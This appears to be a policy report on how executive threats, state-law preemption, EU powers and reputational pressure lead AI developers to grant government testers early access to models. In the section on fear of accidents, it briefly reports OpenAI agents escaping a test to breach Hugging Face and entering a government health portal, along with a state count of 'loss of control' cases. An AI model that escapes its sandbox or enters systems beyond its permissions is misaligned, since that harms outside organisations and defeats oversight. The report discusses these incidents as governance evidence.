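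Secrecy makes it hard for Congress or the public to notice when a company falls short, so political pressure can't add much to whatever officials do in private. Secrecy may not weaken the framework's influence over developers, though, since they can presumably learn what officials want from them.

Another informal request, to hold back new models, came in September and interrupted AISI's early access. On 29 September leading developers joined Trump in signing the voluntary White House Accord. To punish a company for breaking its promises under the accord, the government would have to find an existing law that applied or persuade Congress to pass a new one. The accord also relies on auditors hired by the companies, so CAISI has no obvious role in checking compliance.

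### Did an executive threat replace the legislative one?

There is a good case that the threat of regulation made developers more cooperative. For more than a year after January 2025, only two developers had announced agreements with the centre. The number rose to five once the White House began to consider compulsory review. OpenAI accepted limits on a launch without any public legal order, and Anthropic offered deeper access just as the government lifted its restrictions. Congress passed no testing law during this period, so if a threat explains these changes, it must have come mostly from the executive branch.

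OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in 2025 when they faced little threat from anyone, which suggests that cooperation doesn't depend on threats. There is also no public record of the government penalising a developer for refusing a test. The Pentagon acted because Anthropic wouldn't accept its terms for military use, and the Commerce Department acted because of a reported weakness in a model's safeguards. Companies have learned that this administration will act against them, but they have to guess whether refusing to work with CAISI would provoke it.

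Anthropic's call for regulation complicates both arguments. When it announced its new commitments, the company asked for the rules to be "codified in strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. A company in its position might prefer a statute to more surprise orders. If other companies come to agree, executive threats could make legislation easier to pass by turning its opponents into supporters.

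On balance, the executive branch's threat explains the restrictions on releases well, and probably some of the new access, but much less of the cooperation CAISI already had.

### Did CAISI gain leverage?

CAISI has one structural advantage over AISI because it belongs to the Commerce Department. Lutnick, who oversees it, also controls the export powers that the government used against Anthropic, so a developer that treats CAISI badly is also treating his department badly. AISI has no comparable link to a minister who can stop an American company from selling a model.

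CAISI's researchers also tested the old and new safeguards in the Fable dispute and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment may have helped Lutnick justify lifting the controls. If so, CAISI could give developers help they badly needed, by vouching for them to the official who could end their losses. A company that expects to need that help has a good reason to let CAISI's testers get to know its models early.

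However, agencies other than CAISI made most of the important decisions. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only one of those consulted. The request to OpenAI came from White House offices. Anthropic promised early access to "designated government partners", which lets the government choose the security agencies over CAISI. There is no public evidence that CAISI asked for the order against Fable 5 or could have prevented it.

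CAISI got more work and probably better access, but it can neither decide when to threaten a developer nor promise to protect one that cooperates. Being associated with these powers could even hurt it. Staff who ask for a model without its safeguards now do so on behalf of a department that recently took a model off the market, and a developer's lawyers may advise showing them as little as possible.

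### How do executive and legislative threats compare?

| | Legislative threat | Executive threat |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months or years | Hours, if an existing law fits |
| Legal limits | The constitution | The purposes of the existing law, plus the constitution |
| Predictability | Public bill, usually with the same rules for all firms | Often a private letter to one firm |
| Dependence on one president | Congress must agree to pass or repeal the law | The president's officials can impose and lift the penalty |

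Threats that the government can carry out quickly work well against an industry that releases new models several times a year, and a developer would be unlikely to dismiss an order that could arrive on Friday evening. Acting quickly also gives the government some protection from the courts. The export dispute ended in 18 days, whereas Judge Lin issued her final ruling six months after Hegseth's announcement, although she had paused his designation in the meantime.

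Existing laws may be poorly suited to this purpose, though. The export order barred only foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified nationality could have kept selling Fable 5 in the United States. Procurement laws mainly threaten companies that want government business. Neither kind of law gives officials a right to test a model, so they have to secure testing through a settlement. Congress could instead require access by law, so that companies wouldn't have to guess what might satisfy the government.

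Unpredictable orders can either encourage or discourage cooperation. A developer that doesn't know what will trigger an order may cooperate broadly to be safe, but if the penalty seems unrelated to its conduct, it has no reason to cooperate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a model for a few weeks does a developer 5 units of harm, and that the chance of an order is 0.6 if it refuses a test and 0.1 if it agrees. Agreeing reduces the expected harm by (0.6 − 0.1) × 5 = 2.5 units, so the developer will accept a test that imposes a burden of 2 units. If it concludes from what happened to Fable 5 that the chance after agreeing is really 0.4, the reduction falls to 1 unit and it refuses. The government then has less leverage over testing, even though cooperative developers have more reason to fear it.

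Lin's finding of retaliation adds to this problem. Companies that think the government punishes its critics will avoid criticising it, but they could do that while giving CAISI very little.

Promises made under this kind of pressure may not last either. Short and Toffel found that American factories were less likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators had explicitly threatened them beforehand. Anthropic may well be an exception, since it was working with government testers before the order. Several more releases will make it easier to judge whether it keeps its June promises.

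An executive threat also depends on what one president wants. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty within hours of his inauguration, and a successor could withdraw Trump's scheme as easily. Even within one presidency, the administration went from dismissing AI rules as a burden in 2025 to approving individual models by June 2026. A single adviser's objections reportedly stopped an order on the day Trump was due to sign it. A statute would be much harder to undo, although ministers can also leave a law unused for years, as they did with section 40 in Britain.

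## What does preempting state law do to the leverage?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and other state legislatures have considered one. CAISI enforces none of these laws, but they give American developers another reason to cooperate with it, since a company that works with a federal tester can argue that further state rules are unnecessary. For CAISI, state regulation is an external shadow, a prospect of binding action by a government other than the one seeking cooperation. Congress could remove it through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

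Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law prevail over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by barring states in a statute from regulating a subject. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication, for instance because nobody could obey both. Either way, preemption requires a federal statute or a regulation that an agency issued under authority from Congress. An executive order is only an instruction from the president to federal officials. The president can order them to sue a state but can't cancel a state law.

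### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

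New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two, and with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as part of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to let a government body test an unreleased model. The laws can still help CAISI, because a developer must follow the framework it publishes. If a company commits in its framework to testing by CAISI and then skips the test, it risks a penalty in California. But the company writes its own framework and can leave that commitment out.

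The prospect of stricter state laws probably matters more. A legislature could require testing before release, and a developer can't easily keep a model out of one large state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of the bills presumably dealt with matters other than testing, such as deepfakes, but the total shows that state lawmakers are willing to act on AI.

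The prospect of state laws may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with CAISI in 2025, when neither Congress nor the president looked likely to regulate them. California was writing SB 53 at the time. But Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI faced the same prospect and had no announced agreement with CAISI, so state laws can be only part of the explanation.

### The moratorium and the executive order

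In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI regulation without replacing it with federal rules. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into its budget package, while the Senate Commerce Committee preferred to make the ban a condition of federal funding. The group warned that the moratorium's broad language could sweep away state protections and create a "regulatory vacuum".

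On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Three months later, California's governor signed SB 53. Developers that had hoped Congress would block state laws now had less reason to expect it.

President Trump then tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws. The order also withholds some federal broadband money from any state whose AI laws count as "onerous". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), as replying that a president has no authority "to 'eliminate' state laws or to ban state AI regulation".

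The order doesn't itself displace any state law. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the commission lacks this power too.

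States can still respond to federal pressure before any court rules. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado faced suits from xAI and the Justice Department over its AI Act, and in May it replaced the act with a milder law before any court had ruled.

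The federal government was putting the same kind of pressure on states that legislators put on firms in Halfteck's game. States dropped or softened rules to avoid a fight. Local opponents might have weakened both bills anyway. Still, a developer watching Utah would have learned that it was less likely to face a new state law, even though no federal statute had changed.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

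On 4 June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it would create federal duties in exchange for preempting state law. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept such a deal, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities had persuaded her to support the bill.

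The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says Section 121 would preempt "any state or local law or regulation specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years. It would spare generally applicable laws, common law remedies, and state rules on how people use or deploy AI. Insurance Journal (2026) points out that states would not be able to require developers to test models before release.

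Section 102 would establish CAISI by statute. The centre would write voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems, and license the private auditors that large developers would have to hire. Congress would authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The summary mentions no power to demand a model before release, so CAISI's own tests would remain voluntary.

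The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the preemption clause. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use the clause to challenge other state laws in court.

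The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. Section 9 would forbid a state to adopt or enforce any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Auditing expressly includes any requirement to give an assessor access to a model or its weights, so a state could not create its own right to test models.

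Section 9 covers less than the June clause, but it has no expiry date. The word "new" could also cause a dispute. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill from Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but California could reply that a law in force since January 2026 imposes nothing new.

The later bill would also give CAISI a smaller role. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors and receive the incident reports, jobs that the June draft had given to CAISI.

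Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Late in the month House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's version before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

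### Why would developers ask for a federal law?

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published two days before the June draft, proposes "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules first and Congress then adopts the best of them nationally. Congress would build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, add a formal role for CAISI, and then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks.

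OpenAI also proposes compulsory testing, which neither Obernolte and Trahan's draft nor any of CAISI's agreements requires. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and say how it responded. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

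A company may ask for a federal law that preempts state rules because it expects the federal law to cost it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects state rules to cost it 20 units over the coming years and a single federal law to cost 12. If the federal law replaces the state rules, the developer saves 8. Congress can hardly threaten the developer with such a law, but it can threaten not to pass it, which would leave the developer to deal with the states.

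The federal law then becomes a reward, and CAISI may benefit while developers try to earn it. If good relations with the centre raised the chance of the law by 0.3, they would be worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to this developer, enough to cover a cost of 2. A company that wants Congress to make CAISI the national tester has an obvious reason to show that CAISI's tests work. But CAISI can't grant or withhold the reward, and lobbyists may be able to win it without any testing. Once the law passes, the reward can't encourage further cooperation.

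Developers also disagree about how strong the law should be. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's plan, calls this sharply different from OpenAI's approach. A developer that supports "federal regulation" may therefore support a version that would require it to do little more than it already does.

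Khan's main objection is that Congress could displace the state laws before their federal replacement works. OpenAI says preemption should come once the federal framework is in place. But Congress can preempt state law with a sentence, whereas the evaluation methods, agreed definitions and qualified assessors would take years to build. Khan also notes that the compulsory test binds developers only to the extent that CAISI can finish it on time. A developer would have little reason to want a better-funded CAISI if an overstretched one meant that more of its models were released untested.

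The text of the FRONTIER Act supports part of this worry. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks and arrange their first audits, but Section 9 does not delay preemption past enactment. If a court read Section 9 as covering SB 53, California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement up to a year before the federal one applied.

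### Three kinds of preemption

The earlier inequality shows how each kind of preemption would change a developer's decision. In this example, the same developer faces only one threat, a binding state law. It loses 2 by cooperating and would lose 20 under the law. The chance of a law is again 0.30 if the developer refuses to cooperate and 0.15 if it cooperates.

| Arrangement | Expected saving from cooperating | What the developer does |
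|---|---|---|
| No preemption | 0.15 × 20 = 3 | Cooperates |
| Permanent preemption, no federal duties | 0 | Refuses |
| The same for ten years | 3 ÷ 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 1.16 | Refuses |
| The same for three years | 3 ÷ 1.1³ ≈ 2.25 | Cooperates |
| Preemption in exchange for federal duties | 0 | Only what the federal law requires |
| Federal minimum, states might add rules costing 15 | 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 | Cooperates |
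| Federal minimum, states might add rules costing 8 | 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 | Only what the federal law requires |

Preemption with no federal duties, as in the moratorium proposed in 2025, is the worst case for CAISI. Developers would no longer have to fear state regulation, and Congress would have asked for nothing in return. Congress would also have less to offer developers if it tried to regulate later, because it would already have given them what they most want from a federal law.

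An expiry date preserves some of the threat, because the developer knows that the states will be able to act again. The calculation in the table uses a discount rate of 10% a year and assumes that today's cooperation will still influence state lawmakers when the ban ends. At 20%, even a three-year ban reduces the saving to about 1.74, and the developer refuses to cooperate. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, said of a three-year ban that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

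If Congress preempts state law in exchange for federal duties, the effect on CAISI's leverage depends on those duties. A law requiring pre-deployment testing would make the leverage unnecessary for the tests it covered. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would instead require the very largest developers to give private assessors access to unredacted materials and records. Developers could still be free to refuse CAISI's own requests, such as a few weeks' access to a model with its safeguards off, after the threat of state law was gone.

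The bill would create one new threat by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first. A developer might cooperate with government testers to avoid such an order, or to get it lifted sooner. But the bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. The government would have to state the basis for any order and the conditions for lifting it, so the informal pressure that developers felt in June 2026 would lose some of its force.

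Under a federal minimum, every developer has to meet the federal duties, and any state can still add to them. The leverage comes only from the additions, so a strong minimum leaves less of it than a weak one. In the example, the states would have to threaten rules costing more than about 13.3 beyond the federal law before the developer would cooperate voluntarily. This isn't a problem if the federal law already requires the access CAISI needs, but it would be if the law required reports and audits and CAISI still had to ask for everything else.

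The figures overstate the states' influence because they are based on the assumption that state lawmakers notice and care whether a company cooperates with CAISI. A legislator in Sacramento may not know how many days CAISI had to test a model, and may want a bill for reasons unrelated to testing. If cooperation lowered the chance of a state law by 0.05 instead of 0.15, it would save the developer only 1. The developer would then refuse to cooperate even without preemption, so preemption would take nothing away from CAISI.

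### The case for one national rule

The most familiar argument for preemption is that states impose different duties on the same product. In a 2025 draft statute, Dean Ball argued that a "proliferating patchwork" of rules on how developers design, train and release models burdens interstate commerce and especially hurts startups and open-source projects. The chief economist of the CCIA, a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on the trade group's assumptions.

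At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, gave an example of conflicting requirements. Some online safety rules require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. His example concerns online services rather than catastrophic risk. On frontier AI, OpenAI itself says that the three state laws "share common requirements". A company can meet both California's 15-day limit and New York's 72-hour limit by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The present burden looks tolerable, though it could grow if more states wrote laws with their own definitions and thresholds.

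The argument from expertise is better. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes classified knowledge, secure computers and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. The federal government can assemble these once, whereas fifty states would compete for the same few people. A dangerous model can also harm people outside the state that failed to regulate it. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

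Another argument for preemption is political. The industry and many Republicans want it, and offering it may be the only way to get binding federal duties through Congress. On this view, the threat of state regulation is most useful as something to trade for a federal law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have already made such a law attractive to developers, and a national testing requirement would be much more useful to CAISI than an uncertain influence over what California does next. If supporters of regulation refuse the trade, they may keep the state laws and never get a federal one.

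But the trade is hard to undo if federal regulation proves weak. Congress might set a compute threshold that better training methods soon make obsolete, or fail to fund the regulator it created. A later president might appoint an under secretary who enforces very little. Without preemption, California or New York could respond with a stricter law, and developers would know that. Preemption without an expiry date removes that option, and states could regain it only if Congress, whose inaction was the problem, passed another law.

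This reply is especially strong for CAISI because the federal government has been an unreliable sponsor. The centre has lost directors within days or months, and the administration that oversees it dismissed AI rules as a burden, then took a developer's model off the market. State governments change too, but not all at once. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships in November 2026 and will hold 30, so the threat of state legislation has probably grown just as Congress considers limiting it.

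A federal minimum addresses much of the worry about inaction, and Butler favours something close to it, with Congress matching the strongest state protections and the courts resolving direct conflicts. The industry would gain less from this than from full preemption, because companies would still have to monitor every state legislature for stricter laws. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective", which could be unclear since a state might demand faster incident reports but weaker audits. Trahan had not released the full text of her new version by the end of November.

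## What else could explain or sustain developers' cooperation?

OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the US centre in 2025, when federal regulation looked very unlikely, and AISI's access deepened while British ministers postponed their AI bill. The threat of a domestic law can't easily explain either development. Political scientists have found a similar puzzle in weak states, where companies sometimes provide public services even though the government can't force them to.

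Börzel and Risse (2010) argue in *Governance without a state* that such cooperation can work without a strong shadow of hierarchy because other pressures can replace it. Börzel describes four. The first is fear of disorder, which she calls the "shadow of anarchy". For example, multinational companies in South Africa paid for HIV/AIDS programmes because their businesses needed healthy workers and the state wasn't providing enough care. The second is the external shadow, which can come from a foreign government or an international organisation. The third is pressure from customers, who can punish a well-known brand for behaving badly. The fourth is pressure from the people around a company, who may hold it to shared norms. South African mining firms press each other to behave well, since one bad firm can lower share prices across the industry.

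Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does it Take*, adds that all four substitutes depend on a working state somewhere. Markets need some regulation, and an external threat needs a foreign government that can carry it out. She was writing about countries whose governments are too weak to impose rules, whereas Britain and the United States could pass a testing law and have so far chosen not to. Because the domestic threat never quite disappears in the AI case, it is hard to observe any of the substitutes on its own.

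### Useful results and fear of accidents

A developer may let AISI test a model simply because it wants the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. An exchange of model access for expert advice doesn't depend on a threat.

A recent cyber test shows what AISI can offer developers. On 1 December 2026 the institute published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a US security company helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Both models gained control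 of the research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Even so, OpenAI learned something about its models that would have been expensive to find out alone.

AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards disabled, so it still had deep access to OpenAI's models after the disruption in September. It plans to run the same test on other companies' models.

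But a developer that cooperates for the results could get them elsewhere. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four private evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive source code, training data and mid-training versions of models, depending on what they are studying. If private groups can do most of what AISI does, its results become less valuable to developers. AISI would still have the standing of a government body and its links to the intelligence and security services, which matter most for tests involving weapons and cyber attacks.

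OpenAI announced these agreements after a summer in which its agents entered other organizations' systems. In July its agents broke out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Australian officials disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government health data portal in June. Fear of such incidents is the closest thing in AI to Börzel's fear of disorder. A company whose agents attack outsiders can lose customers, and every developer may suffer if the public concludes that nobody can control the technology.

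The incidents may explain some of the cooperation in late 2026, but they came too late to explain how it began. AISI tested its first unreleased models in 2024, and three more developers signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, before either breach. The incidents also made a law more likely, so a developer that cooperated in September 2026 could have been worried about its agents, about Parliament, or about both. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) sets out the Commons science committee's letter of 4 September to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about OpenAI's July escape.

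Fear of accidents doesn't always increase access. It may have encouraged OpenAI to let outsiders study its models, but it also gave the White House a reason to keep new models away from foreign testers. Börzel warns that substitutes can cancel each other out, though she doesn't discuss this combination.

### Reputation and the White House commitments

Most buyers of AI models can't judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous, so they may value an official tester's opinion. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a sceptic could have dismissed its warning about the model's hacking abilities as marketing. AISI was the only non-American government body with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star. The findings supported Anthropic's warning. According to CEPA, a Washington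 think tank, AISI warned that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

Reputation should also encourage companies to keep public promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI companies had done so. Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Their promises included having outsiders test their models, protecting the models' weights from theft, and reporting what the models could do. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

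The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Peer pressure among leading developers could explain this, but so could the fact that they have the most safety staff and the most models to report on.

Apple's score is evidence against explaining cooperation simply by reputation, because few companies have a more valuable brand. The comparison may be a little unfair, since Apple signed a year after the first group and had only five months to publish evidence. The scores on protecting model weights are more informative. The companies averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Customers can't see how well a company guards its weights, so a company that cares mainly about its reputation has little reason to spend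 money on guarding them. However, companies also have good security reasons not to publish their defences, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have kept promises without publishing evidence.

The study's cutoff date, 31 December 2024, was just under three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The commitments remained in place after that, so repeating the scoring for 2025 and 2026 would show whether companies disclosed less once the threat of federal regulation receded. The existing scores cover only one point in time and include no comparison with companies that made no promises, so they can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour.

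Wang and colleagues also fault the government for not creating a way to monitor the promises. A company concerned about its reputation will take the most care over what outsiders can check, so a developer could keep announcing government tests while giving AISI less time or a less useful version of the model.

### Staff opinion, a dropped pledge and lawsuits

Developers compete hard for researchers, some of whom care strongly about safety. Some also have former colleagues at AISI. A company that refused to let AISI test a model might therefore have to justify the refusal to its own employees. In September, former engineers and senior figures from large AI companies warned of a possible catastrophe if development continued unchecked, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico. The warning shows how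 strongly some people feel after leaving, but it is weak evidence of how much influence they had as employees.

Anthropic's pledge to pause development is a harder test of norms, because keeping it could have been very expensive. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published plan for managing the risks of more capable models, committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

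No government had made Anthropic promise to pause, and none penalised it for dropping the pledge. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up or pull ahead, while everyone shares any gain in safety. The pledge therefore had the same free-rider problem as voluntary testing, but a company gives up much more by pausing than by testing. Börzel argues that incentives can get companies to make promises but that lasting compliance requires them to accept the norm as their own. Anthropic had written this norm itself and still gave it up when competition made keeping it too damaging.

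A few weeks of government testing burdens a developer far less than a pause, and Anthropic promised the US government more access in June. The dropped pledge therefore doesn't show that the company would abandon testing too. But it suggests that norms only weakly support the most burdensome kinds of access, especially if a company's competitors refuse to provide them.

Lawsuits could give developers another reason to cooperate. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. IT Pro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 cases that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. A developer that expects to be sued may want evidence that it took reasonable care, and a government test before release would help. But if the testers found a danger and the developer released the model anyway,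 their report would be strong evidence for the plaintiff. A developer might therefore welcome the tests but try to keep the findings out of writing.

California's suit can't explain how developers behaved before it was filed. It is also a poor example of an alternative to government threats, because a state official is using existing law against a company.

### Can AISI benefit from the EU's powers?

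The European Union has the legal powers that AISI lacks. Since August 2025, its AI Act of 2024 has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

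The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. It can request access to the model through a software interface or to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is grounds for a fine. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore have to pay up to €600 million for refusing access.

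These powers help AISI only indirectly, because Britain is outside the EU and the Commission can't order a company to cooperate with a British institute. The Commission must also keep what it learns confidential. The Act lets it share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement, but AISI isn't a regulator, so Britain would probably have to negotiate an arrangement that covered the institute.

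The Act may help AISI more by making it easier for developers to let AISI test their models. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which generally calls for independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that has to prepare a model for outside testing anyway can let AISI test it with little extra work, and AISI's test might help satisfy EU regulators. But the company could instead hire a private evaluator and tell AISI that it has already done enough.

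The Act is a weak guarantee of early access. The Commission's powers concern models that a company places on the EU market, so they probably don't cover a model that only American organisations can use. The Commission is also supposed to evaluate a model when documents don't answer its questions or when it is investigating a systemic risk, so its evaluations are more like investigations than routine tests before every release.

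There is little sign so far that the EU's powers have increased AISI's access. Developers were giving AISI early access two years before the Commission could fine them. When OpenAI announced its agreements with private evaluators, it linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. In September Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, its Mythos 5 model but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, so this isn't a direct test of the Commission's power. Still, AISI had tested Mythos before release in June without any legal powers, according to a minister's statement to the House of Lords that month, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

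### How did AISI lose access in September 2026?

A foreign government reduced AISI's access in the autumn of 2026. The episode began with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, confirmed in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have. The Indian Express reports that, according to AISI, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

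De Zoete also said in the letter that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

According to TNW, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. That seems to overlook Google's late delivery of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says that Anthropic refused a second time within a month, but AISI's letter confirms only the refusal involving Mythos 5.1.

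The White House's role is less certain. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cyber policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had reviewed them. Politico's sources were an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior official, who said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. In a statement, the British government said that AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, but did not say whether AISI had lost access.

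Some later accounts made the request sound stronger. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Politico described a request, and nobody has published a legal order. It isn't clear when the White House made the request, so Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 before receiving it. The request and Anthropic's decision probably had a common cause, since Anthropic was already coordinating access with the US government, but the company has not explained why it withheld the model.

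On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had relented after lobbying by Narayan, and that AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name them all, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

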